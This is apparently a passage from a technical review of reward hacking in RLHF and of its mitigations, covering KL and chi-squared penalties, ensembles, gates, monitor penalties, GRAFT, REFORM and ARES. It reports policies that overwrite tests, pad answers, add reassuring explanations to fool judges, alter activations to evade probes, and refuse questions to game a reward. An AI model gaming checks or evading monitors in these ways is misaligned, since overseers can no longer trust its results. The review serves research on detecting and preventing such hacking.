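The A/B test was a weak check partly because it measured thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward. A user preference for agreement would have raised both the reward and the ratings measured in the test. A validation judge similarly stops being independent once its verdicts enter the reward. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

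### Later regrets and hidden groups

A rater usually judges a response before acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ratings can change afterwards. In the study, 200 people asked a chatbot about products with hidden features, such as a television's resolution, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot immediately, then again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. For a policy trained on immediate feedback, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. Its regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

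An average win rate can also hide a group of users whom the policy serves worse. Suppose 60% of users prefer the current checkpoint's responses 70% of the time, and the other 40% prefer them only 35% of the time. The overall win rate is 56%, even though the second group usually prefers the earlier checkpoint. If the first group makes up 80% of the raters, the win rate rises to 63% without any change in the policy. Developers can see such differences only if they record who the raters are and report results by group.

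The results of human comparisons also depend on the mix of prompts. When Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed each topic separately, extra bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and 15% higher odds on education, though the estimates for smaller topics are uncertain.

### When the judge shares the raters' bias

The gap between the judge's and the raters' win rates does not show errors that both make. Let *W* be the win rate that well-informed people would give after careful thought, and let *b*<sub>J</sub> and *b*<sub>H</sub> be the amounts by which the judge and the raters overstate it. The gap is then

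$$G = (W + b_J) - (W + b_H) = b_J - b_H$$

If careful readers would prefer the policy's responses 45% of the time, but the judge and the raters both prefer them 60% of the time, the gap between the judge's and raters' win rates is zero. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because it corrects the judge's win rate toward the raters' 60%.

A judge that learns from biased labels is likely to agree with human raters more than the correct answers do. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters, while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. A developer who validated that reward against human labels would therefore have considered it better than the answer key.

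### Which errors the remedies remove

Using expert raters can remove errors caused by not knowing the subject. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions. Unlike the users of Search Arena, they penalised irrelevant citations (−0.154) about as strongly as they rewarded supporting ones (0.155). A second expert agreed with their verdicts 82% of the time.

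It is less clear that expert raters avoid biases of presentation, such as a preference for longer answers. Zhao and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.141 in SciArena, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. But Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found no significant effect of length after accounting for how much unique content each response had. The raters may have valued the additional content in longer answers. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that raters on another science platform preferred answers with many citations to more selective ones, even when the answers said little about the cited work.

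More time should reduce errors from hurried reading, but it would do little to reduce raters' preference for answers that agree with them. Wen and colleagues' raters used their full three minutes, while the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Nobody has yet tested how many of the trained policies' wrong answers such a group would accept.

Tools help raters check claims they would otherwise take on trust. For example, software can mark which quotations match a source word for word, which exposes invented quotations but not real ones that are misleadingly selected. Access to a tool isn't enough, though. In the programming experiment, raters could run the code and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training. If a wrong program fails a random 20% of tests, running three tests has a 49% chance of exposing it, and running 34,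 the average number per problem in the dataset, has a chance above 99.9%. The additional tests must differ from those the policy has learned to pass.

Tasks with known answers, mixed in among the others, measure how often raters approve wrong responses. If raters approve a share TPR of correct responses and a share FPR of wrong ones, the true share of correct responses is

$$c = \frac{\text{approval} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

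Suppose a policy is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so overall approval is 60.5%. If training raises the false positive rate (FPR) from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' first experiment, approval rises to 72.5% even though accuracy is still 50%. The formula estimates accuracy correctly with the new FPR, but gives 81% with the old one. Developers therefore need to remeasure the FPR on the current checkpoint's answers. The correction also applies only to kinds of task with known answers.

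Style control removes the statistical association between presentation and votes. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, Δ<sub>*f*</sub> is how much more of feature *f* response A has than response B, and γ<sub>*f*</sub> is how strongly that feature goes with winning. Suppose the current checkpoint wins 58% of comparisons, and each of its responses leads by one standard deviation in bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues found that such a lead went with 19% higher odds of winning in their model with only formatting features. Removing that advantage lowers the win rate to about 54%. But if the style difference is the same in every pair, developers cannot separate it from a difference in quality using these comparisons alone, and would have to estimate γ from other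 models' responses.

The adjustment may also remove real quality, since clear structure can make an answer more useful. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 French-ranked models by at least ten places, but the new ranking did not match capability tests better. Its correlation with one broad index was 0.64, versus 0.72 for the raw votes. *RSI Arena* found that style control barely changed the correlation between votes and benchmark progress (0.72 with it and 0.73 without). Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that varies presentation but not content. Developers can also show every response as plain text, as SciArena does. This prevents formatting from affecting the vote, but it also hides any benefit formatting has for readers.

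Delayed ratings remove errors caused by false expectations. Liang and colleagues trained a second policy on verdicts that an AI judge gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the user's decision. People's immediate ratings showed almost no difference between this policy, at 3.69, and the policy trained on immediate feedback. After learning the outcome, people rated the second policy 3.71 and the immediate-feedback policy 2.65, and the regret rates were 23% and 64%, respectively.

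Participants in the shopping study learned a clear outcome within minutes, while the results of personal advice may take months to appear. Continued use is a poor substitute for those results because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic AI. A developer who rewarded return visits would therefore reinforce the same bias.

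## Limits placed on the policy's optimisation

Checks by other judges and by people can reveal that training has gone wrong, but they don't remove the training judge's errors from the reward, so developers also limit how the policy optimises the score. They can keep the policy close to its starting model, change the score itself, or change which responses the policy learns from.

### What the KL penalty does

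With a KL penalty, training maximises the average score minus a charge for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[S(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A few lines of algebra give the best possible policy, whose form DPO relies on. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

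where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives *S* = β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*, and substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*.

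The score affects this policy only through the factor *e*<sup>*S*/β</sup>. Because the score is the sum of quality, bias and noise, a point of bias raises a response's probability exactly as much as a point of quality. If a response scores one point higher than a rival, training multiplies its probability relative to that rival's by 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by 1.6 when β is 2. This holds whether the extra point comes from better advice or from a warm closing line, so the penalty slows movement towards bias and movement towards quality equally.

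It does distinguish common responses from rare ones. Suppose a feature appears in a share *p* of the starting model's responses and adds *b* points to the score, regardless of what else the response contains. Its share under the best policy is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.2 points raises the frequency of a habit from 20% of responses to 65%, but raises that of a one-in-a-million oddity to only seven in a million. A KL penalty should therefore work better against gibberish than against wordiness or flattery.

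*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy trained to answer maths problems, using a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a constraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had begun to raise its scores with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented most of this reward hacking.

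The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a constraint on the policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, because the policy had begun to gain undeserved points by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented most of this.

Other policies have learned to exploit their judges despite the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking with each. Even rare behaviour can spread during training if it earns enough reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a KL penalty on hard programming problems whose tests the model could overwrite. The untrained model almost never did so, but the model learned to overwrite the tests in all ten runs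 without further safeguards.

The penalty's effect also depends on where developers apply it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies it only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, so the responses can still change. In three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The paper's experiments suggest that a model learns to hack partly by changing how it represents the task.

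### Replacing KL with χ² divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a different measure of distance, χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1$$

χ² divergence penalises large shifts toward rare responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's responses contains an exploit. Raising that share to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.014 and a χ² divergence of 0.08. Raising it to 10% gives 0.37 and 9.8, respectively.

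This measure also gives a guarantee about quality. Rescale the judge's score and true quality so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the starting model, and let *r* be their correlation, which must be positive. The part of the score unrelated to quality then has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of that part by at most its standard deviation times the square root of χ². The rest of the gain must come from quality:

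$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If *r* is 0.7 and the score has risen by 1.2 standard deviations at a χ² of 2, quality has risen by at least 0.27 standard deviations. At a χ² of 4, quality may have fallen despite the same rise in score. Kwa and colleagues proved that limiting KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed.

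Laidlaw and colleagues report less reward hacking with χ² than with KL in four settings, including RLHF. But like KL, χ² measures distance and not direction, so it slows good changes too. Developers also need human labels to estimate *r*.

### Stopping early

Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and limits the number of updates, which usually keeps the policy closer to its starting model. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so in their experiments the penalty worked much like stopping earlier.

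Early stopping assumes that the policy makes real improvements before it starts exploiting the judge. That was true of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, but less so of the legal-question run in *Better Call Reward*, where accuracy fell early on. Stopping also ends training on every kind of prompt at once, so a developer who stops when one exploit appears gives up any progress the policy was still making on other prompts.

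Developers need a signal from outside the reward for when to stop training, such as a frozen validation judge. A candidate that takes less compute is the size of the gradient used for each update. In the maths experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it rose when hacking began. Penalising large gradients also curbed the hacking and gave better final accuracy than the KL penalty. The gradient penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that if an exploit lies in such a region, the penalty could cause hacking and the gradient could be a misleading signal.

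### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously. The blog post *Mitigations for Reward Hacking* gives two common rules:

$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}} = \min_i r_i(x,y), \qquad R_{\mathrm{UWO}} = \operatorname{mean}_i r_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \operatorname{std}_i r_i(x,y)$$

Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score, while uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Suppose three models give one response scores of 8, 8 and 8, and another 10, 9 and 5. Both average 8, but the second response gets 5 under WCO and 5.8 under UWO when λ, the penalty's weight, is 1.

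Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023 in a simulation modelled on Gao and colleagues' and found much less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately as well as finetuned separately. Even then, policies exploited errors that all the members shared. If every model adds two points for a warm closing line, the lowest score and the average both rise by two, and the disagreement doesn't change.

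Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Zhou's panel of three judges, in effect a worst-case ensemble, became easier to fool when a policy trained against it.

Both rules score unfamiliar responses pessimistically, on the assumption that the models' scores vary more for responses unlike their training data. Pessimism makes sense because training steers the policy towards responses that a judge overrates and away from those it underrates. Some good responses are lost, but the policy has fewer overrated ones to exploit.

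In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies against flawed graders on a task whose true reward a program can calculate exactly. With one overly generous grader, the policy learned to pad its responses. The grader's score ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes.

### Bounded rewards and caps

Very high scores often contain more error than information, so some developers flatten the top of the scale. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes Preference As Reward (PAR), which replaces the raw score with the reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats a reference response:

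$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Raising the lead over the reference from zero to one point adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from five to six adds only 0.004. Even an error of 1,000 points cannot push the reward above 1. In tests with Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, PAR's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least five percentage points higher than those of competing methods. AlpacaEval also relies on an AI judge, so this result doesn't establish that people prefer the responses.

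GRPO can undo much of PAR's flattening because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 4, 5, 5 and 6 points above the reference, the best one's advantage is 1.41 with raw scores and still 1.04 with PAR, although its bounded reward is only 0.006 above the group's average. To preserve the flattening, developers would need a variant without the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

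A cap limits the average of a particular score instead. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for rewards that combine several scores, each of which tracks human ratings only up to some point. If a judge scores helpfulness and warmth separately, and ratings stop improving once average warmth passes 7, training can maximise the total subject to average warmth of at most 7. A multiplier λ enforces the cap *c*:

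$$R = S_{\text{total}} - \lambda\,(S_{\text{warmth}} - c), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar S_{\text{warmth}} - c)\big)$$

η is a step size. While average warmth exceeds 7, λ grows until extra warmth no longer pays, and it shrinks again if warmth falls below the cap. *IR³* (2026) proposes a similar multiplier, which it compares to a thermostat, to hold down the part of a reward that its method attributes to hacking.

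Finding the cap requires ratings of policies at several score levels, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that the cap depends on how the scores correlate with each other. Their experiments used a small dialogue model and automatic text metrics in place of human ratings. A cap on an average score also allows a policy to mix very warm and very cold responses.

### Gates instead of sums

Adding several rewards lets a policy collect the easy ones and neglect the main task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes an agent that earned separate points for correct answers and for desirable behaviours. By step 1302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The book argues that changing the weights only moves the exploit, and recommends rewarding behaviour only when the answer is correct. If each of three behaviours is worth 0.2 points, a wrong answer that shows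 all three earns 0.6 when the rewards are summed, but nothing when they depend on a correct answer.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) tested a gate on tasks that call for files such as spreadsheets. The gate was a program that gave every missing or malformed file a reward of zero. A judge using a rubric gave partial credit to plain text saved under a Word file's extension, and policies increasingly exploited this. In a run without the gate, the training reward collapsed after step 40. With the gate, the reward rose steadily. The gate worked because a program can reliably check whether a file is valid, but few qualities that matter in preference finetuning are so easy to check.

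Some developers use an AI judge to withhold reward from hacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examined code that had passed its tests. Submissions it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. A hack that the judge fails to detect still receives full reward.

### How a penalty can move the exploit

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, observed a related problem in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that the passages supported, according to an automatic checker. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> are the pass rates of copied sentences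 and of those the model writes itself, then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

When copied sentences pass 95% of the time and the model's own sentences pass 80% of the time, increasing the copied share from 40% to 70% raises the reward from 86% to 90.5%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without two common defences. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. All figures except word counts are percentages. "Empty" sentences are those that pass the checker based on the question alone. Exact match is the share of reference answers that appear in the response.

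| Measure | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |
| Copied text | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |

The KL penalty held copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty on copying reduced copying, but the policy then refused nearly two-thirds of the questions, and its exact-match score was even lower than with no defence. Across four models and five datasets, the two penalties led to at least one such shortcut in about nine out of ten cases.

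Pham and colleagues' own method credits a sentence only if the model wrote it, the passages support it and it adds information beyond the question. Training compares each sentence with all the others in the group, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. In the median case, the error rate of the model's own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%, but two AI judges rated the complete answers about the same as the starting model's.

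Another response is to add penalties as the policy develops new habits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) did this for counselling and creative writing. Its first penalty for creative writing, introduced at step 10, targeted circular, pseudo-profound dialogue.

A fixed penalty can work if it covers every exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves arithmetic puzzles by writing code and can cheat only by altering files, and a simple comparison always detects the changes. A fixed penalty for tampering suppressed cheating while real performance kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

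### Penalising flagged responses or dropping them

Detecting most exploits requires a fallible monitor, such as an AI judge or a *probe* (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations). Developers can subtract points from the scores of flagged responses, or they can screen those responses, which means dropping them from the update.

Suppose GRPO samples eight solutions to a programming problem. One is correct, two cheat and five fail. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and the monitor catches one of the cheats.

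| Response | Advantage with a 3-point penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Unnoticed cheat | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Flagged cheat | −0.58 | No update |
| Failed solution | −0.58 | −0.63 |

Both methods reward unnoticed cheats as much as correct solutions. The penalty also discourages flagged cheats, which helps suppress cheating but teaches the policy how flagged cheats differ from unnoticed ones.

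Wong and colleagues compared these methods in ten runs per setting. With a simple penalty based on either a probe or the judge Qwen3 235B, most runs still learned to overwrite the tests. When the penalty came from the judge, 29% of cheating solutions included a reassuring explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. These tricks also worked on judges that weren't used in training. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%.

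Policies trained against the probe first exploited its existing mistakes. Their internal activations then changed in ways that lowered the probe's readings. Screening prevented the second kind of evasion but not the first, and it did not help with the AI judge.

Monitors with random errors did better than real ones of similar accuracy, because the errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. When a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25.

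Light penalties failed to stop the cheating, but with the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into incorrect answers that served only to lower that score. Cheating was less common on easier problems even without a monitor, occurring in 60% of unmonitored runs on the easy set and all of those on the hard set. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems.

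Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive monitor, easier problems and a stronger judge in two other tasks. In medical chat, where the reward favoured agreement with patients' mistaken guesses, hacking fell by 23 percentage points, to the level seen in training without the loophole. In biography writing, where the reward favoured invented details, hacking fell by 86 points, compared with only 9 points with a probe and screening.

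A probe's reading can also be added directly to the training loss, so that each update adjusts the model's weights to lower it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared this approach with putting the reading in the reward, in three runs each. Putting the reading in the reward kept hacking near zero throughout. The best direct penalty failed in one run, and the others eventually failed in all three. By step 720, none of the monitors used for direct penalties could flag known examples of hacking at their original thresholds.

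### GRAFT

Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT) uses the monitor to decide where the model stores what it learns. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of new neurons to a frozen model, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes responses with both adapters switched on, and the reward function scores them. The monitor's verdict doesn't change the reward.
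2. Unflagged responses update both adapters.
3. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also practises with the forget adapter switched off, usually on a separate task that offers no way to cheat.
5. After training, developers delete the forget adapter.

The policy gains nothing by evading the monitor, since a flagged cheat earns as much as an unnoticed one.

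Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzles, but used a monitor that detected only one of three ways to cheat, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the policy stopped doing this and instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of responses. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the policy had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses cheated before the deletion. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When every response updated both adapters, 22% still cheated after the deletion, so the routing was necessary.

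One explanation is that a policy with an easy, rewarded exploit is under little training pressure to find others. This fits the puzzle results, where the unmonitored cheats never spread. It cannot explain the smaller experiments in which the model used unmonitored exploits throughout training and GRAFT still removed them. In those experiments, what the forget adapter learned from flagged cheats may have carried over to unflagged ones.

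GRAFT often learned the main task less well than a penalty did. If the policy starts cheating in every response, it has no honest responses to learn from, and deleting the forget adapter can also delete useful skills. In two of six small test environments, performance fell almost to zero without the practice in step 4. Ward and colleagues also chose environments in which penalties fail, and their reinforcement learning monitors followed simple rules. Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works with an AI judge as the monitor, or when the reward is an AI judge's opinion of open-ended writing.

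### Costs and evidence compared

| Constraint | Failure addressed | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Drift toward rare, strange responses | Slows good changes as well as bad | Curbed hacking of a small maths judge; failed for Liu and colleagues at four strengths |
| KL penalty on the prompt only | Changes in how the model represents the task | Extra loss term to compute | Hacking below 3% in three tasks |
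| χ² penalty | Large shifts toward rare responses | Slows good changes; guarantee needs human labels | Better than KL in four settings |
| Early stopping | Decline late in training | Loses later gains; needs an outside signal | Useful when quality peaks late, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run |
| Ensembles | Errors that judges don't share | Several gradings per response | Less overoptimisation in 2023 tests; shared errors remained |
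| Bounded reward | Extreme scores | Weak signal among good responses | Win rate at least five points above rival methods, according to an AI judge |
| Cap on each score | Overuse of a known score | Ratings at many score levels | One small dialogue model, without human ratings |
| Gate | Points earned without doing the main task | Needs a reliable check | Stabilised training on file-writing tasks |
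| Penalty for flagged responses | Exploits the monitor detects | Can teach evasion | Worked with complete detection; with partial detection, 26% of responses still cheated |
| Screening | Changes in activations that evade a probe | Leaves flagged exploits unpunished | Stopped those changes but not all hacking; no benefit with an AI judge |
| GRAFT | Exploits the monitor misses | Some loss of task performance; extra practice task | Near-zero cheating in an 8-billion-parameter model; untested with AI judges as monitors |

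## Repairing or assisting the judge during training

Constraints on the policy leave the judge's errors in place, so a policy that trains for long enough may still find one it can exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, suggests that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, argues that the main problem is a lack of labels for the new kinds of output that optimisation produces, rather than an inaccurate judge. Developers can correct the training judge as training proceeds while keeping the validation judge frozen, because scores from different versions of a judge aren't comparable.

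Suppose the training judge gives a checkpoint an average of 7.8 out of ten. Developers then retrain the judge to stop giving extra points for warm closing lines, and the next checkpoint scores 7.1. The drop could mean that the policy got worse or that the judge got stricter. If a frozen validation judge's win rate for the policy rises from 61% to 64% over the same period, on enough prompts to rule out chance, the policy has improved by the frozen judge's standard.

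If the developers had retrained the validation judge as well, the 64% would be as hard to interpret as the 7.1. They could use the new version to rescore the earlier checkpoint's saved responses. If those responses scored 66%, the apparent rise would become a fall. Rescoring makes the numbers comparable again, but the validation judge still wouldn't be independent if both judges were trained on the same new labels, because they would share any errors in those labels.

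### Retraining on fresh labels

In iterated RLHF, the current policy generates new pairs of responses, people label them, and developers retrain the reward model before the next round. This trains the judge on the kinds of response the policy has recently begun to produce. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds.

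Like Gao and colleagues, they simulated human labels with a larger "gold" reward model. It had 7 billion parameters, while the training judges had 70 or 160 million and the policy had 410 million. Each round added labels on responses to 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The gold model never changed, so they could compare its scores across rounds.

In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences if each round's policy restarted from the original finetuned model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

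| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training the judge | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds gave the highest gold scores |
| Source of the reward | The latest judge, the average or lowest score from all judges so far, or one judge with their averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter judges; with larger ones, the average and lowest scores came close to the best setting |
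| Starting policy | The original finetuned model, the previous round's final policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | The original model was the most reliable |

Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the judge had new labels. Blending the weights led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover. Improving the judge therefore does not necessarily undo what a policy learned from a worse one.

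The fourth judge was trained on all the labels collected so far, four times as many as the first judge had, so its advantage may come from quantity alone. The judge trained on only the latest labels is a better test of whether fresh labels help, because it had no more labels than the first judge. The policy trained against it still avoided the collapse.

Wolf and colleagues also put the scores from the training judge and the gold model on a common scale and compared their full range. The scores were most alike when the policy's responses resembled the labelled ones, and they diverged again as the policy moved further from those responses. This happened in every round, so even a retrained judge can go out of date before the round ends.

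As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors in the gold model would go unnoticed. Human labellers, unlike the gold model, could also change their standards between rounds.

Some methods save money by having a language model label the policy's latest responses. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that updating the judge is not enough if it and the policy settle into hacking that is harder to detect. AI labels make this more likely, because an exploit that fools the labelling model enters the judge's training data as an example of a good response.

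Developers can also change the reward without retraining the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model reads the policy's responses during training and adds a description of each new hacking pattern to a list. A judge checks later responses for the listed patterns, and the policy loses reward when they appear. Training continues while the language model works, and each updated list takes effect at the next batch. The reward model stays the same, but the total reward changes whenever the list does, so, like a retrained judge's scores, it can't be reliably compared over time.

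### REFORM

These methods correct a judge's error after the policy has begun to exploit it. Developers can also search for errors before training the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Train one policy on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels reversed. The first should write good responses and the second bad ones.
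2. Have the first policy write a response token by token. At each step, choose from its most likely tokens one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good response that the reward model underrates.
3. Do the opposite with the second policy, to produce a bad response that the reward model overrates.
4. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad one if it scores above the original chosen response.
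5. Add these responses to the preference data with the correct labels, and retrain the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model was most confident, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%. They then altered test responses with padding, repetition, misspelled harmful words and capital letters. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, the accuracy of the main 7-billion-parameter model fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which is a difference of three and nine of the 512 test pairs.

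Each new response gets its label from the policy that wrote it, without separate annotation. The label can be wrong, because steering a good policy toward low scores may produce a response that deserves a low score. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the responses matched their intended labels, but did not include the verdicts in the training data. They suggest that people could label the responses instead.

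Gemini also rated policies trained against the repaired reward model as less harmful. But the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they don't show how long the repair would keep working under further optimisation.

### ARES

A judge's error does the most damage when the policy makes the matching mistake. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful requests on which both the policy and the reward model fail. An attacking model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request. In one example, a forensics expert asks for help making a deepfake for a courtroom demonstration.

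The attacking model also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, and the reward model scores both. The policy writes its own answer, which an AI judge rates for harm from 0 to 5. When an attack succeeds, later attacks become more likely to reuse its ingredients.

The researchers then finetune the reward model on the cases it got wrong before training the policy against it. Otherwise, the reward model would continue to reward some of the harmful answers.

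ARES raised the share of safe answers on the HarmBench test from 75% to 95% for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The same two-stage repair with 10,800 general safety examples raised it to 88%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10% with ARES and to 9% with the general examples. When the researchers attacked the repaired system again, they found failures at a rate of 4.3%, down from 63.5%.

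Repairing the reward model seems to have contributed to the gain. A policy trained on 3,000 ARES attacks with the original reward model gave safe answers on 86% of HarmBench, while the full method reached 91% with 2,000 examples.

ARES depends heavily on its AI judge. The researchers argue that they avoid circularity because the judge only helps find failures and the policy trains against the reward model. But the judge decides which of the policy's answers are harmful, and some of those answers become training data for the reward model, so the judge's errors can still affect the reward. An AI judge also measured the final safety rates.

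To test the judge, Liang and colleagues had three security researchers label 100 responses. The researchers agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Labels from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched 98% of the "safe" labels and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. The responses came from the search for failures, before the repair, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge grades the repaired policy.

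### Adversarial Reward Auditing

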